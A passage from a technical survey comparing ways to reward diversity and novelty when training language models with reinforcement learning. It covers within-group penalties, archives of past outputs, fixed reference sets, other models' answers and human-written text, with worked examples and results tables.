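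Liu and colleagues argue that comparing only current samples misses long-term patterns, but they did not train a policy with such a comparison. Their penalty also stops growing once a cluster holds seven mistakes. The policy gives 16 responses to each question per step, so one step can produce a cluster of that size. Keeping mistakes from earlier steps in the archive may therefore contribute little to the gain.

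### Repetition across rounds of self-play

The evidence for comparing against a long archive is stronger in self-play. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues followed R-Zero through five rounds and found that its problems became more like one another and more like those of earlier rounds. Over the same rounds, R-Zero's penalty for shared wording within a batch kept falling, which wrongly suggested that the problems were becoming more varied.

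GPT-4o compared each new problem with its three closest predecessors, and the share it classified as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Its instructions were strict and counted two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core technique, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

The R-Diverse system keeps a penalty for repetition within the batch and adds a memory of all valid problems from earlier rounds. If s_max is a new problem's similarity to the closest stored problem and s_mean is its average similarity to all of them, the memory penalty is

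$$P = \tfrac12\,[s_{\max}-0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[s_{\text{mean}}-0.25]_+$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A problem with a closest similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 loses 0.25. That is a large penalty, because the reward for suitable difficulty is at most 0.5. The average term also catches problems that copy no single predecessor but belong to a type the questioner has already used heavily.

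The system also changes how it measures similarity. A coding model turns each problem into a short Python function without descriptive names, and an embedding model compares the functions. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits then looks much like one about cars and motorcycles. In addition, 30% of the solver's training problems come from the memory, so that it doesn't lose older skills as the questioner's problems change.

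Li, He and colleagues removed these parts one at a time when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which separates the effect of the memory, including replay, from that of the new similarity measure. The table gives the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The score for the version with neither change is from R-Zero's best round.

| | Batch penalty only | Batch penalty and memory |
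|---|---|---|
| Without the skill-based measure | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| With the skill-based measure | 49.6 | 52.6 |

The memory alone added 1.4 points, the skill-based measure alone added 0.5, and the two together added 3.5. It makes sense that the combined gain is larger than the sum, because an archive can only discourage repetition that its distance measure can detect. However, R-Zero's score had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, close to the untrained model's 42.6. Compared with R-Zero's 42.9, either change alone looks far more valuable.

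Replay explains only part of the memory's benefit. Removing the memory penalty while keeping replay lowered performance by 2.7 points, and removing replay while keeping the penalty lowered it by 1.4. Without the penalty, replay added less than 0.3 points. Replay therefore seems to help mainly by offsetting the forgetting caused when the penalty pushes the questioner towards new problems.

Differences of this size are uncertain. On one of the seven benchmarks, the 2025 AIME competition, R-Diverse's score varied between 2.2 and 16.0 across rounds, which is enough to shift the average by two points. The long-term contrast is more convincing. R-Diverse improved in every round, and its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, while R-Zero lost nearly all its gains.

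### A short memory for research ideas

An archive reward had no clear benefit in a more open-ended task. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose improvements to AI training code. An automated system implemented each idea, ran the experiment and used the result as the reward.

After training with GRPO and no diversity term, the average idea improved but the best one did not. When the task was to speed up the training of a small language model, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 epochs. One replaced a normalisation layer with an older kind, and the other averaged the model's weights over recent checkpoints.

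The researchers then penalised ideas for sharing words with ideas from the previous epoch. The similarity between epochs stayed steady, but the penalty did not markedly improve the results. They also tried showing the policy earlier ideas and their results in the prompt, saw no significant improvement in the early epochs, and stopped.

This is weak evidence against archives, because the penalty had obvious gaps. Ideas were compared only with those from the previous epoch, so a policy could avoid the penalty by alternating between weight averaging and a new normalisation layer. The comparison was also based on words, so the policy could reword an old idea. And if all the ideas in a group were equally similar to the previous epoch's, subtracting the group's mean would cancel the penalty. Si and colleagues also tested the penalty on the task of improving GRPO itself, but they had counted the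 two common ideas on a different task.

### Using both references at once

Song and colleagues expect the two references to complement each other. An archive brings new answers into the group, and variety within the group keeps the policy from narrowing too early. None of their runs used both, but a small calculation shows why the combination could work.

Take answers A and B again, with qualities 1.0 and 0.9. Each response earns its quality, plus the share of its groupmates that differ from it, plus the share of the archive that differs from it. If a is the share of A in the archive, the policy with the highest expected reward for its group gives A with probability

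$$p = 0.525 + 0.25\,(1-2a)$$

Suppose the archive begins with only A. An archive reward alone would make the policy switch entirely to B. With both terms, the best policy gives A 27.5% of the time. If each round adds its own mixture to the archive, the share of A rises to 45.6%, 48.6% and 49.8% over the next three rounds and approaches 51.7%. Every checkpoint gives both answers, and the policy still corrects for what it has overused.

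The result depends on how the two terms are weighted. If the group term has a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, the policy again responds to an archive full of A by writing only B. GRPO makes this more likely when the group term is part of the reward, because subtracting the mean weakens the group term but not the archive term.

The references can be combined in several ways. R-Diverse subtracts separate penalties for the batch and the memory, so the designer can set their weights independently. ExTra puts past solutions and current groupmates in a single set, so it needs only one weight.

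Another option is to multiply. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, trained a model for emotional-support conversations with groups of four replies. They divide each reply's reward by one factor for its similarity to the other replies in the group and another for its similarity to earlier turns of the conversation:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1+\tau s_{\text{group}})(1+\tau s_{\text{history}})}$$

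Here τ is close to 0 for very short replies, such as greetings, and close to 1 for long ones. A long reply with an average similarity of 0.5 to both references keeps about 44% of its reward. Two judge models rated the resulting conversations 78.5 out of 100 for diversity, compared with 67.9 without the division. Their average rating across all qualities rose from 86.6 to 88.9, but their safety rating fell from 96.3 to 91.6. An automatic measure of overlap between replies hardly changed.

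Wang and colleagues removed both factors together, so their test doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. The history they used contains the conversation so far, which the model can still see when it talks to users, rather than an archive of training outputs.

R-Diverse provides the best evidence that adding an archive to a group or batch penalty helps. It does not show whether the batch penalty is still needed with an archive, because Li, He and colleagues never removed that penalty while keeping the archive. None of these studies trained the four versions of the same policy needed to answer that question: one with neither reference, one with each alone, and one with both.

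The case for an archive is weakest in open-ended writing. Song, Kempe and Munos could count answers because each question had few of them, and they note that their methods apply only to such tasks. DARLING uses something close to their group penalty for stories, and an archive could use its classifier to count kinds of stories. But a story prompt may allow far more than 50 kinds, in which case most counts would stay near zero for a long time. During that time, the archive would give nearly every new story the same bonus, and the model would learn little from it under GRPO.

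## Measuring against a fixed set of model-written outputs

Early in training, an archive of stories is of little use for measuring novelty, because nearly every story is unlike those already in it. A designer can avoid this by filling the reference set before training starts and leaving it unchanged. The texts can come from the model as it was before training or from other models.

Albalak and colleagues used the model's own answers. They sampled eight answers to each of 21,075 prompts from Qwen3-8B and stored them. During training, a response y earns its mean embedding distance from the eight stored answers to the same prompt, z₁ to z₈:

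$$\mathrm{Dev}(y)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} d(y,z_k)$$

They call this deviation. The set holds 168,600 answers, half as many as Diversified GRPO generates in two passes through the prompts.

Eight answers are a small sample of what a model writes. If the starting model gives an answer 10% of the time, the chance that it is missing from all eight stored answers is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With 64 stored answers, the chance falls to 0.1%.

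Because deviation is averaged over the stored answers, copying one of them also lowers the score only slightly. If jokes on different subjects lie 0.4 apart, repeating one of the eight stored jokes scores 0.35 and a joke on a new subject scores 0.40. Two of the trained systems still sometimes told the original model's joke about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field.

Deviation rewards a model for moving away from the old answers, but not for making its new answers differ from each other. Like any fixed reward, it favours a single best response. In Diversified GRPO, Albalak and colleagues multiply deviation by a response's quality and its distance from the other responses in its group, and the variety still has to come from that group distance term.

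### What adding deviation changed

Albalak and colleagues trained three systems with and without the deviation term: Diversified GRPO, DARLING and creative priming, which trains a second model to write hints.

In the table, diversity is the mean distance between a model's answers to the same prompt, and deviation is the distance to the nearest of 64 original answers, both multiplied by 100. The last two columns count distinct answers among 64 samples. The last column excludes answers within 0.2 of an original answer or below the original model's average quality on that prompt.

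| Training | Diversity | Quality | Deviation | Distinct answers | Distinct, new and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 90.5 | – | 18.1 | – |
| Diversified GRPO | 26.0 | 87.5 | 14.1 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO, deviation | 34.0 | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 11.7 | 93.6 | 10.1 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING, deviation | 18.0 | 88.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 31.2 | 88.2 | 21.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
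| Creative priming, deviation | 33.4 | 85.7 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The deviation term moved all three systems further from the original answers, and all three lost quality. DARLING moved the most, because without the term it had stayed close to the original answers. Diversified GRPO's quality fell by ten points and it gave almost four fewer distinct answers, even though its answers were further apart on average.

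Distance can grow without new ideas because embeddings also reflect length and style. With deviation in the reward, Diversified GRPO's average answer was 23 tokens long, compared with 261 for the original model. DARLING's answers averaged 410 tokens, and 86% of them contained lists, twice the original model's share. Albalak and colleagues measured style only in the runs with deviation, so these figures don't show how much of the change the deviation term caused. But a designer who wants new content should check for changes in length and style before trusting a deviation score.

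Even when training changes the content of an answer, the policy may only switch to the next most obvious one. When asked to name one UFC fighter, the original model answered Conor McGregor. The first samples from Diversified GRPO and DARLING were both Khabib Nurmagomedov, another of the sport's most famous fighters. Training tends to find the next most likely answer before rarer ones because the policy already samples it fairly often.

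Some of the new answers were bad. When asked for the coolest unsolved problem, a model trained with Diversified GRPO once wrote "primes + even numbers = infinity." The answer was 0.46 from the nearest original answer and got a quality score of 11 out of 100. Albalak and colleagues tried to recover quality by raising the quality term to powers of up to 2, but average quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. They conclude that giving quality more weight has little effect on the trade-off.

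The quality term's low threshold is a simpler explanation. A response with a reward-model score of 0 already has a quality term of 0.993, and squaring that gives 0.987. Raising the threshold would be a better test, because it would separate good responses from mediocre ones.

Longer training also continued to increase deviation after diversity had stopped growing. These are the results for DARLING with the deviation term:

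| Passes through the data | Deviation | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 91.5 |
| 6 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 93.1 |
| 10 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 88.4 |

Larger groups had a similar effect on Diversified GRPO. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raised deviation from 25.6 to 33.5 but lowered diversity from 34.0 to 28.6. The number of distinct answers that were both new and good peaked at 15.3 with groups of 32, then fell to 9.7 with groups of 64. Choosing settings by deviation alone would have favored the largest group and the longest run.

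### Training a second model to write hints

In creative priming, the model that answers the user never changes. A second copy of Qwen3-8B reads the prompt and writes a short hint, such as advice to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in the era described. The frozen model then answers the prompt with the hint in front of it. For each prompt, the trainer samples eight hints and eight responses to each hint, or 64 responses in all. It gives each hint one reward, the product of six factors:

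| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Response creativity | quality times deviation, averaged over the hint's eight responses |
| Variety under one hint | distance between the hint's own responses |
| Variety between hints | distance from responses to the prompt's other hints |
| Hint quality | a judge model's rating of the hint |
| Hint variety within the prompt | distance from the prompt's other hints |
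| Hint variety across prompts | distance from hints for other prompts in the batch |

Only the last factor discourages repetition across prompts, and it applies to the hints rather than to the stories, so very different hints could still lead to many stories about a girl called Maya.

Albalak and colleagues designed the method to avoid what they call the creative paradox. Ordinary training makes successful outputs more likely to recur, but a creative output is no longer new once it recurs. They argue that training should reinforce the process that leads to creative answers rather than the answers themselves. The trainer rewards only hints, so it never directly reinforces a particular response.

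The paradox is real for a reward that stays the same throughout training. It is much weaker when the reward depends on the group or an archive, because a successful answer then loses reward as it becomes common. When Gao and colleagues trained the answering model directly with Team-GRPO, the quality of its answers rose, and the number of distinct answers rose slightly.

Creative priming doesn't fully avoid reinforcing content either. GRPO makes successful hints more likely, and hints can contain ideas for the answer. One hint for the time-traveller prompt included the example "a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light", and the response described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal. Rewarding that hint makes stories about strange tablets more likely, much as rewarding the story would.

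The experiments also changed several things at once. The hint writer's reward has more terms for variety than the rewards of the other two systems. Variety under one hint depends only on that hint's responses, so it avoids the distortion that GRPO causes in group rewards. The KL penalty keeps the hint writer close to its starting point, whereas in Diversified GRPO it keeps the answers close to the original model's, which opposes the deviation term.

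Some of the benefit comes from simply using hints. With an untrained hint writer, diversity rose from 12.3 to 20.6 and quality stayed about the same, but the number of distinct answers rose only from 18.1 to 20.0. Training the hint writer then nearly doubled the number of distinct answers.

Models trained to answer directly also wrote useful hints. Albalak and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-8B hints from different models and measured the effective number of distinct answers that were both new and good. The number was 1.5 with hints from an untrained model, 2.8 with hints from the model trained with Diversified GRPO, 3.2 with hints from the one trained with DARLING, and 4.7 with hints from the model trained to write them. Direct training had evidently taught the Diversified GRPO and DARLING models something about producing unusual ideas, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version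 of the paradox.

The strongest evidence for creative priming is that its hints work on models it never trained with. The number of distinct answers in 64 samples rose from 2.8 to 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5.5 to 32.3 for GPT-5.4, and quality improved for both. The method is therefore useful whether or not the paradox explains it. However, it requires an extra generation step for every answer and is limited by what the answering model can already do.

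The effect of the deviation term, which rewarded hints for moving Qwen away from its stored answers, transferred too. On four larger or newer models, hints from the writer trained with this term moved answers 0.04 to 0.05 further from each model's usual answers than hints from the writer trained without it. Habits shared among the models could explain this, but so could hints that make any model write strange things.

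### How alike different models are

The stored answers of one model can stand in for those of many if models share habits. Otherwise, moving the policy away from one model may bring it closer to another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of strong similarity between models. The study drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 25 models. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for an advertisement for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some of the same phrases word for word.

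Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller cluster of answers described time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much these figures prove. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

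The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate cluster and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Neither paper has a matched set of human answers, so we don't know whether people's answers would be less repetitive. The river is a very old human metaphor for time, so people might use it often too.

Considerable similarity still remains after the re-evaluation. Pairs in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, and there were many other rare images. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the claim that the answers form two clusters, but not that they concentrate on one image.

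Their results also show a weakness in deviation rewards based on embeddings. A similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 means that two different ideas are typically only 0.28 to 0.30 apart. Some are closer together than two versions of the same idea, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. A policy can therefore earn some of the reward for a new metaphor by rewording the river metaphor. A classifier that recognises repeated ideas, like DARLING's, would make this harder.

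Changing the prompt alone also made answers more varied. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery increased variety in the embeddings, though the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to rule out chance. A designer should try such prompts before training a model, and compare any trained model with the prompted ones.

### Where the shared habits come from

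In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the habits to pretraining. They began a reply with "Sure! Happy to help." and let base models, which have had no post-training, complete a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared in 100 samples.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
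| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Any of the three models could supply the reference set for doubt and language, but the choice matters for time. Suppose the distance between two metaphors is 1 if they use different images and 0 otherwise. A thief metaphor then scores at least 0.87 against Llama's answers alone, even though Olmo and Qwen usually write one. If half the reference set comes from Llama and half from Qwen, the thief metaphor scores at most 0.62, while an image that neither model uses still scores 1. A designer who wants the policy to avoid typical AI answers should therefore store answers from several model families.

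Fortier and colleagues also tested how easily fine-tuning can change a model's most common metaphor. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic. When the example used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48–92% of later answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river, and the sandwich became common only after the training data included five to seven copies of the example.

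A deviation reward has a similar problem. It can favour the sandwich only after the policy has written about one, so it will probably strengthen the thief first. The evidence is narrow, though, because it covers metaphors on five topics and the fine-tuning tests used one base model.

### Training away from other models or stock responses

None of the papers discussed here reports a training run that rewards distance from another model's outputs. The closest is *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026), which trained a model to help researchers answer peer reviewers' comments. Replies earned a higher reward if they differed in meaning from a collection of generic, templated replies, as scored by an earlier version of the same model.

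A list of stock replies lets the designer choose exactly what to discourage, and it leaves out the ordinary good answers that a random sample of old outputs could include by accident. A model that judges meaning can also catch a reworded stock reply. But the list covers only the clichés that someone has noticed, and the policy can develop new ones.

He and colleagues add this term to three others, for format, reasoning and the quality of the reply, so a weak reply can make up some of its lost reward by being unusual. In their main tests, they remove each of the other three terms in turn but never this one. The model's good overall results therefore don't show what the stock list contributed.

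### Two developers who train away from each other

Measuring novelty against other models' outputs raises a problem that doesn't arise with the model's own past outputs, because the other developers may be doing the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a model that describes time as a river, when a thief would be an equally good image. Each developer stores the current answers of the other's model, trains their own model until it reaches the best response to them, and then collects a new set.

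| Round | Both train at once (Ana, Ben) | They take turns (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | river, river | river, river |
| 1 | thief, thief | thief, river |
| 2 | river, river | thief, river |
| 3 | thief, thief | thief, river |

If Ana and Ben train their models at the same time, both models switch from the river image to the thief. They keep switching together between the two images and never differ. If they take turns, Ana's model switches to the thief in the first round. Ben then compares his model with Ana's new answers. His model already differs from hers, so it stays with the river, and neither model changes again.

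Training more gradually can help, but only if the steps are small enough. Suppose Ana's model starts with the river in 90% of its answers and Ben's with 80%, and each round moves each model halfway towards its best response. Their river shares fall to 45% and 40%, then rise to 72.5% and 70%. In the long run, both shares swing together between about one third and two thirds.

If each round covers only a tenth of the way, the shares are 53% and 47% after five rounds. The river is now the more common image in Ana's model and the less common one in Ben's, so Ana's model moves back towards the river while Ben's continues towards the thief. This works only because the models started out different, since two identical models trained this way would stay identical.

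Real developers are closer to the simultaneous case, because they can sample a rival's released model but not the one the rival is training now. Even when the two models learn to produce different images, each ends up with a single image, so giving users of either model variety still requires a group term.

### When the stored set goes out of date

A fixed set of the model's own answers records habits that training may soon remove. Once the model has stopped writing about golden retrievers, comparing new stories with the stored ones does nothing to prevent it from putting a kitchen scale in every story instead. Albalak and colleagues kept their set frozen to compare all methods against the same answers, and they suggest measuring novelty against a model's full history in future work.

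A designer who updates the set should add new answers and keep the old ones, because the policy can return to old answers once they are removed. Keeping them turns the set into an archive that differs from run to run, so scores from different runs are hard to compare. A separate frozen set, used only for evaluation, provides a common measure.

It may be impossible to sample the same outputs from other models again, because the models change or disappear. Providers retired two of the 15 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study while it was under way. A designer should therefore save the texts, which also makes it possible to recompute the distances later with a better embedding model.

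The most common patterns in model outputs seem to persist in newer models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the time metaphors from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer models. The second most common image changed more, from a thief in 4.5% of the older models' answers to a sculptor in 18.4% of the newer models' answers. Training against an old reference set would still discourage the river, but it would reward the sculptor as if it were new.

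## Measuring against human-written text

The reference sets described so far contain only text that models wrote, so they can't show how people would have answered. Designers use human-written text in three easily confused ways. They can reward a policy for writing what people haven't written, penalise it for what it writes more often than people do, or train it to give each kind of answer as often as people do.

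These aims conflict. Suppose that when asked for a metaphor about time, 60% of people choose a river, 30% a thief, 10% a weaver and none a stapler, while the policy chooses a river 90% of the time and a thief 10%. In the table, the distance reward is the share of people who chose a different image. The overuse penalty is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's share to people's share, and it applies only where the policy's share is larger. The matching reward is people's share minus the policy's.

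| Image | People | Policy | Distance reward | Overuse penalty | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.3 |
| Thief | 30% | 10% | 0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Weaver | 10% | 0% | 0.9 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Stapler | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance reward favours the stapler, and would do so even if the policy wrote about nothing else. The overuse penalty discourages the river without favouring any particular replacement. Matching favours the thief, the image that the policy underuses most. Under both the overuse penalty and matching, the stapler would reduce the policy's reward as soon as it began to appear.

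### Rewarding distance from human text

The usual measure of distance from human text is n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the simplest score is the share of a response's n-grams that do not appear in a large corpus, often the model's own training data. This comparison can detect recited text, which a comparison with the model's past outputs would miss.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences of four, five and six words, because nearly all shorter sequences occur in the corpus and nearly all longer ones don't. It combines the share of sequences that don't occur in the corpus with a quality score by taking their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

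N-gram novelty depends on wording. If someone copies a story and replaces every fourth word, every four-word sequence contains a change, so the copy can look almost entirely new. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares meanings instead, defining a text's novelty as its embedding distance from the nearest document in the training corpus. To estimate this, a fast search finds 100 candidate passages and a more precise model compares them with the text. For two families of small models, the stored passages and search indexes took up about 20 terabytes, which is a lot to store and search for a reward that the trainer must compute for every response.

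Davydov and colleagues also measure how close new human writing comes to the corpus, and divide each model's similarity score by that level. A score of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the corpus as new human writing is. A designer could cap the novelty reward at this level, so that the policy earns nothing extra for text that is further from the corpus than that.

A reward for unseen n-grams favors nonsense unless it is capped or paired with a strong quality score. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of OLMo-7B, an open model, from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen n-grams kept rising while quality eventually fell. A policy rewarded for unseen n-grams could produce the same result by choosing less and less likely words. Novelty and quality don't always conflict, though. On a poetry task, the post-trained version of OLMo-7B had a higher share of unseen five-word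 sequences than the base model (71% against 41%) and higher quality (0.62 against 0.39).

The choice of corpus can affect such findings. An earlier study found that post-training makes text less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their results differ because that study searched a large collection of internet text, while they searched each model's training data.

### What professional writers thought of unusual phrases

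*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim et al., 2025) tested whether n-gram novelty identifies creative writing. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction from the New Yorker and passages that models had written from summaries of those passages. They gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions, judging whether each made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

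The odds that a writer would find an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. Still, only about 9% of the ratings for the most n-gram-novel quarter of expressions called them creative. This share is low partly because writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. N-gram novelty is therefore a weak sign of creativity. It also misses many creative expressions, a quarter of which had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary word sequences.

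The more important result for training is that, in text by the two OLMo models, expressions with higher n-gram novelty fitted their context less often. The decline was steeper for the newer and larger model. In human writing, fit did not depend on n-gram novelty. A test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 suggested the same pattern as the OLMo results but was too small to confirm it. The phrase "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", from a GPT-5 passage, scored very high on n-gram novelty but did not fit its context.

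Saakyan and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to maximise n-gram novelty would drift towards odd phrases such as "embarrassed chairs", although they did not train one. As with any fixed reference set, the model could also earn the same reward for using the same phrase in every story.

The quality score is supposed to prevent this, but a judge model may not detect it. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 look for the expressions that the writers had marked. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most of the marked expressions and marks few others. GPT-5 scored 41 for novel expressions (random selection scored 10), but only 13.5 for expressions that didn't fit (random selection scored 2). A judge like this would reward unusual phrases more reliably than it would penalise misplaced ones. Reward models trained on professional writers' edits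 of AI text look more promising, because the passages they scored higher had more creative expressions and fewer that didn't fit.

### Penalising what the model overuses

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, look for words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. For each pattern p they compute

$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where f is the pattern's frequency. The model's frequencies come from 2,000 pieces of creative writing. The human frequencies come from wordfreq, a public list of word frequencies, and for phrases from stories on Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara 85,513 times as often as people do. With common words removed, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text.

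The ratio of model frequency to human frequency is largest for patterns that people almost never write. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in 8 million tokens of model text and 870 times in as much human text. The ratio is only 3.2, but the model text uses the phrase nearly 2,000 more times. Ranking patterns by ratio will therefore mostly pick out odd names and stock images, while ranking by the difference in frequency would pick out common filler.

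Some of the ratio also reflects genre. "Stammered" has a ratio of 2,043, but wordfreq covers many kinds of text and the model wrote only fiction, where the word is more common. Comparing the model's stories with human-written stories would give a fairer figure.

Paech and colleagues turn the ratios into training data as follows:

1. Put the most overused words and phrases on a ban list.
2. Let the model write until a banned phrase appears, then go back to its first token, make that token less likely and sample again.
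3. At each such point, record the text so far, the rejected token and the other plausible tokens. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is Elara and the alternatives are Madelyne, Nadia, Freya and Isolde.
4. Train the model to prefer the alternatives.

For the last step, they compare two training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected text. Their own method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), raises the scores of several alternatives to the rejected token at once, stops when those alternatives lead it by a set margin, and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The table gives results for Gemma. Suppression is the fall in banned phrases, and vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model. Judge models rated both kinds of writing.

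| Training | Ban list | Suppression | Writing quality | Very long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Both methods used the same training pairs, so the gap comes from the training method and not the human reference. Keeping DPO closer to the original model reduced the damage but also weakened suppression.

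A ban list doesn't specify how far to reduce each phrase. If training cuts the use of every listed phrase by 90%, one that the model used 1,000 times as often as people do is still 100 times too common, while one that it used three times as often falls to less than a third of the human rate. The model also replaces listed phrases with its own next choices, so it may start to overuse the name Isolde instead of Elara. Recomputing the ratios of model use to human use during training would address both problems, because the trainer could drop a phrase from the list once its ratio reached 1 and add others as they became overused.

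### Overuse that a group doesn't reveal

In Massaro's sample, models wrote "one of the most" about once every 2,900 tokens. A group of eight 300-token stories would therefore contain it 0.8 times on average. If it occurs at random, about four in five groups would contain it at most once, and a reward that compares stories only within a group would not penalise it in those groups. The name Elara, like Maya, can appear once in every group of eight without penalty. It would then appear in 250 of 2,000 stories, and a comparison with human frequencies would detect that overuse.

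A shared archive would also record the 250 Elaras, but it would record "he said" far more often, and the counts alone give no reason to treat the two differently. Human-written text provides a normal frequency for each phrase, so the penalty can apply to "Elara" and not to ordinary English.

### Matching how often people give each answer

Matching goes a step further and rewards what the policy writes too rarely. If h(y) is the share of people who give answer y and π(y) is the policy's share, the reward is

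$$r(y)=h(y)-\pi(y)$$

In the time metaphor example, the rewards shrink as the policy's shares approach people's, and at 60/30/10 they are all zero, so GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. A diversity bonus would keep pushing towards equal shares, while matching keeps the river the most common image because it is the most common among people.

The trainer has to estimate π(y) from samples. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses the share of the other responses in the group that give the same answer. Scoring the group as a whole would not work, because every response would get the same reward and GRPO would subtract it.

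Subtracting the group's mean still pushes the policy slightly towards common answers. By their formula, a policy trained towards a 60/30/10 split of answers settles at about 64/29/6 with groups of eight responses and 60.4/29.9/9.6 with groups of 64. If the count includes the response being scored, groups of eight settle at about 69/29/2. With groups of two, the policy gives only the most common answer, as GRPO did in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment by Gao and colleagues.

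Arabi and colleagues wrote the target distribution into the prompt, so the model could match it without prior knowledge of people's opinions. When asked to flip a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a 68% probability before training and 4% after. On opinion questions that stated how people had answered, training reduced the gap between the model's shares and the stated ones from 0.26 to 0.03, where 0 is the score of a perfect sampler. When the prompts left out the numbers and the model had to infer them, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

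They also trained the model with a reward for valid answers and a bonus for entropy, which encourages variety without any target. The model's gap on the main training distributions rose from 0.48 before training to 0.66. The coin shows why, since the most varied policy gives heads half the time, which is 100 times too often. These tasks each have one correct distribution, so the result doesn't show that diversity rewards harm story writing, which usually has none. The bonus also measured the spread of next-token probabilities rather than the distance between responses.

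### Stronger rewards for rare answers

The difference h − π is small for rare answers even when the policy produces them far too rarely. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it with rewards derived from three other measures of how far apart two distributions are. All four rewards are zero when the policy matches the target. The table applies them to the time metaphors, assuming that the policy now writes 89% rivers, 10% thieves and 1% weavers.

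| Measure | Reward | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | h − π | −0.29 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Forward KL | h/π − 1 | −0.33 | +2.00 | +9.00 |
| Reverse KL | ln h − ln π | −0.39 | +1.10 | +2.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((h + π)/2π) | −0.09 | +0.35 | +0.85 |

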